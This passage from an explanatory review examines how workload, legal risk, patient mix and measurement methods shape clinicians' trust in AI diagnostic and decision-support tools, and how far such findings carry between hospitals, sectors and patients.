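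Workload changed what the radiologists found useful. A radiologist at a busy specialised hospital in Kenya cared most about having urgent cases put first. With five X-rays waiting, the radiologist would reach the last in about 20 minutes, but at that pace the last of 100 would wait almost seven hours. A radiologist at a small Danish imaging clinic worried that a subtle tumour would go unnoticed until the patient came back years later, and wanted the tool as a second check.

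The risk of being sued could also affect how a hospital sets up the tool. A senior radiologist at a large Kenyan general hospital said that private hospitals face far more legal cases than public ones, so their managers would want the software "to catch it all", which would irritate some radiologists. Two hospitals in one city could therefore buy the same model but get different numbers of false alarms because their legal risks differ. A study of trust at one would then be a poor guide to trust at the other.

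The mix of patients changes a tool's value even when its accuracy stays the same. The X-ray software that Starke and colleagues discuss detected 99.8% of abnormal X-rays in a Finnish test of about 10,000 images, but correctly classified only 36.4% of normal ones. If 900 of 1,000 X-rays at an imaging clinic were normal, the software would spare radiologists from reading about 328 of them. At a specialised hospital where only 300 were normal, it would spare them about 109, so radiologists there would have less reason to value it.

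A correct finding can also be useless. The prototype correctly marked a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung on an X-ray shown to one Danish radiologist. The radiologist pointed out that all three might be much better than a week earlier, in which case the patient's doctors already knew about them and nothing was urgent. The prototype had no access to earlier images. It would seem more useful at a clinic where most patients arrive without a diagnosis.

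Senior radiologists, who spend a minute or two on a chest X-ray, were impatient with a tool that pointed out the obvious. One suggested that it check the finished report for omissions. A junior radiologist in Denmark preferred to form an opinion first and then see as much of the AI's information as possible.

Zając and colleagues recommend letting users choose which functions of an AI tool they want. This would probably make the tool acceptable in more places, but it would make findings about trust harder to transfer, because two departments could use the same product in quite different ways. A radiologist might also switch off detection of a finding that seems obvious, and then overlook it.

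These differences are plausible, but the study cannot measure them. Five of the seven sites had only one participating radiologist, so apparent differences between clinics may just reflect individual views. All four juniors worked at the same Danish hospital, so their views may not match those of juniors in Kenya. Five of the seven Kenyan radiologists saw only the earliest version, a set of mock-ups, while the Danish ones saw working prototypes. Nobody used the tool in routine care, so participants were mostly predicting what would help them.

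### What systematic reviews add

Systematic reviews gather many small studies, which should make it easier to see which findings hold across settings. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of trust. *An integrative review on the acceptance of artificial intelligence among healthcare professionals* (Lambert, Madi and colleagues, 2023) covers acceptance in hospitals, and *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026) covers the views of family doctors and patients.

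| | Tun and colleagues | Lambert and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 27 | 42 | 32 |
| Period searched | 2020 to November 2024 | 2010 to June 2022 | 2020 onwards |
| Setting | Hospitals and primary care | Hospitals only | Mainly primary care |
| Most common locations | United States (12), Europe (7) | Europe (13), Asia (12), North America (10) | North America (20), Europe (7) |
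| Qualitative studies | 16 | 18 | 15 |

Most of what is known about trust comes from interviews. Tun and colleagues report that 19 of their 27 studies (70%) assessed trust this way. That count is a little too high, because it includes two studies, of 119 and 297 people, that they elsewhere call cross-sectional surveys. Interviews, including those in Amsterdam and Zurich, are better at uncovering reasons for trust than at showing how common or strong each reason is.

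The review sorts the reasons into eight themes: transparency, training, usability, clinical reliability, validation, ethics, human-centred design, and customisation and control. A hospital could use them as a list of topics to ask its staff about, but not to decide whether to spend money on training or on a better interface.

The 27 studies are also not fully independent. Three concern the same tool, a calculator that advises on blood transfusions, and two of those list 119 participants each, who may well be the same people. If perceived risk comes up in all three, that is evidence about only one tool. Interviews about the TREWS sepsis system appear in both this review and Parsons and colleagues' review, so a reader who found the same theme in both might count one hospital twice.

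Results conflict most in the hospital review. In three of its studies, staff said decision support reduced medical errors, but staff in an emergency care study said it caused them. In one study, 36 of 40 pharmacists and physicians thought an automatic alert improved care for patients with kidney injury, while staff in three others described fatigue from frequent alerts. Surgeons worried that robots would make operations longer, but the nurses and theatre staff in the same study did not. Two studies found that age had no effect, but in a third, 56% of younger participants would have used automatic pain recognition, compared with 40% of older ones.

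Many of these findings may conflict only because they concern different tools. Lambert and colleagues group kidney alerts, surgical robots, electronic triage and pain recognition together, but staff have no reason to feel the same about all of them. An alert that appears twice a week and is usually right could improve care in one hospital while one that appears 40 times a shift exhausts staff in another, and averaging the two results would misrepresent both hospitals.

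Staff agreed more about three factors. Loss of professional autonomy and poor fit with the workflow hindered acceptance wherever studies examined them, while training helped. In one study of an electronic triage system, about half of the nurses who had taken one training course used the system, compared with 83% of those who had taken two and all of those who had taken three. Lambert and colleagues note that motivated nurses may have chosen to attend more courses, so the figures do not prove that a third course would persuade a reluctant nurse to use the system.

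Reviews can introduce mistakes. The hospital review's results section reports that 42 of 47 users of a machine-learning tool (89.4%) noticed no increase in workload, but its discussion reverses this finding and reports that the same 89.4% expected an increase. Any single figure from a review is worth checking against the original study before a manager bases a purchase on it.

The primary care review covers a narrower range of studies than its title suggests. Chan and colleagues excluded hospital-only studies and diagnostic tools, such as image readers, that do not directly shape the consultation. Almost two thirds of the included studies come from North America, most are exploratory, and the researchers did not assess their quality. They conclude that adoption depends more on trust, workflow and the doctor-patient relationship than on a tool's technical capability.

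Capability may matter less, but studies that mostly ask people for their views cannot establish this. Testing it would require giving clinicians tools of different accuracy and comparing the effect with that of, for example, a better or worse interface. The emphasis on relationships may also be particular to family medicine, where doctors know some patients for decades. A radiologist who never meets the patient has less reason to worry that a screen will interfere with eye contact.

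### Sectors outside health

Few studies compare healthcare directly with other sectors, even sectors where research on trust in automation began. Of the 40 studies in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, only one names any sector outside health. This UK study concerns remotely operated robots with a signal delay in surgery, nuclear reactor maintenance, underwater exploration, bomb disposal and space.

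Whether a finding carries over may depend more on the task than on the sector. A study of robotic arms can find common ground between surgeons and reactor engineers because both have to move an arm that responds late, and both need to understand what the system can and cannot do. Such a study is much less informative about a nurse deciding whether to believe a sepsis alert, even though surgery and nursing are both healthcare.

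Older research on consumers supports this idea. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for those that seemed objective. Describing a task in more objective terms raised their trust. The Chinese nurses who accepted AI for records but not for comforting patients made a similar distinction. But consumers choosing for themselves are not accountable for harm to others, so the size of the effect may be quite different among clinicians.

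Sectors also differ in how quickly users find out that a tool was wrong. A pilot can check an altitude reading against another instrument within seconds, but a nurse who dismisses an alert may never learn what happened to the patient. Findings about how fast trust falls after a failure, such as those from the drone experiment described earlier, therefore apply best to clinical tasks with quick feedback, like reviewing a drafted note.

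Studies also measure trust in different ways, which makes sectors even harder to compare. Only 15 of the 40 studies in the same review define trust, and no two use the same definition. Suppose nurses rate their trust in an alert at 3.1 out of 5 and bank staff rate their trust in a fraud detector at 3.9. If the nurses were asked how willing they were to act on the alert, and the bank staff were asked how reliable they thought the detector was, the gap may come from the questions rather than the sectors. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask both groups the same questions about tools with the same error rate.

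### Clinicians compared with patients

Recent American polls show how much a question's wording can affect the answers. In a Gallup survey, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Two weeks earlier, the Pew Research Center had reported that 60% would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). The same person could easily give both answers, since "relied on" suggests a doctor who no longer checks the AI's decisions.

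Clinicians seem to underestimate how open patients are to AI. In *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026), only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 percentage points below the share of patients who said they were. The 36% does not measure clinicians' own comfort with such decisions.

Patients and staff also trust AI for different reasons. Chan and colleagues found that patients' trust in AI depends largely on trust in their doctor, and that patients worry about privacy and losing human contact. Clinicians worried more about accuracy, workflow and liability. A nurse who uses a tool every night also sees how often it succeeds and fails, which a patient rarely does. Studies of patients are therefore a poor substitute for studies of staff, even when both cover the same tool.

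### The case that some factors recur almost everywhere

Some influences on trust recur across settings, so it is possible to make too much of the differences. Accuracy supported trust in all five of the expert panel's examples, from an X-ray reader to a robotic hand. In the interviews in Amsterdam and Zurich, 17 of 18 radiologists mentioned accuracy and reliability. In the studies that Tun and colleagues reviewed, accuracy, reliability or both appear as trust factors for tools that deal with skin conditions, heart rhythm, diabetic eye disease, antibiotic dosing and asthma. Usefulness is nearly as common, and it was central to the 1989 technology acceptance model, which did not concern medicine. Lee and See based their account of trust on evidence from ships and factories, and much of that account fits hospital wards unchanged.

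This view could also explain the conflicting results. Perhaps staff everywhere trust tools that are usually right and save them trouble, and only the tools differ. That would explain why staff liked the kidney alert but found the alerts in the hospital review exhausting. If so, a hospital with no local research could safely predict that its staff will stop trusting a tool that is often wrong and never helps.

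This argument is convincing about which factors matter, but it leaves open how much they matter. People may mention reliability in every interview partly because hardly anyone would call it unimportant. When Spanish professionals rated written scenarios, the AI's stated accuracy affected their trust far less than its explainability did. "Useful" can also mean sorting 100 X-rays by urgency in one hospital and catching a single overlooked tumour in another, and a tool could do one well and the other badly.

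A hospital choosing chest X-ray software could therefore use research done elsewhere to decide what to test with its own radiologists. In a trial of a few weeks, it could count the false alarms per shift, time how long each takes to dismiss, and use old cases to measure over-reliance, as described earlier. If a false alarm takes 30 seconds to dismiss and there are ten per shift, the radiologists lose five minutes and may not mind. At 100 per shift, they lose 50 minutes and probably will mind, even if radiologists in another country gave the software a good trust rating.
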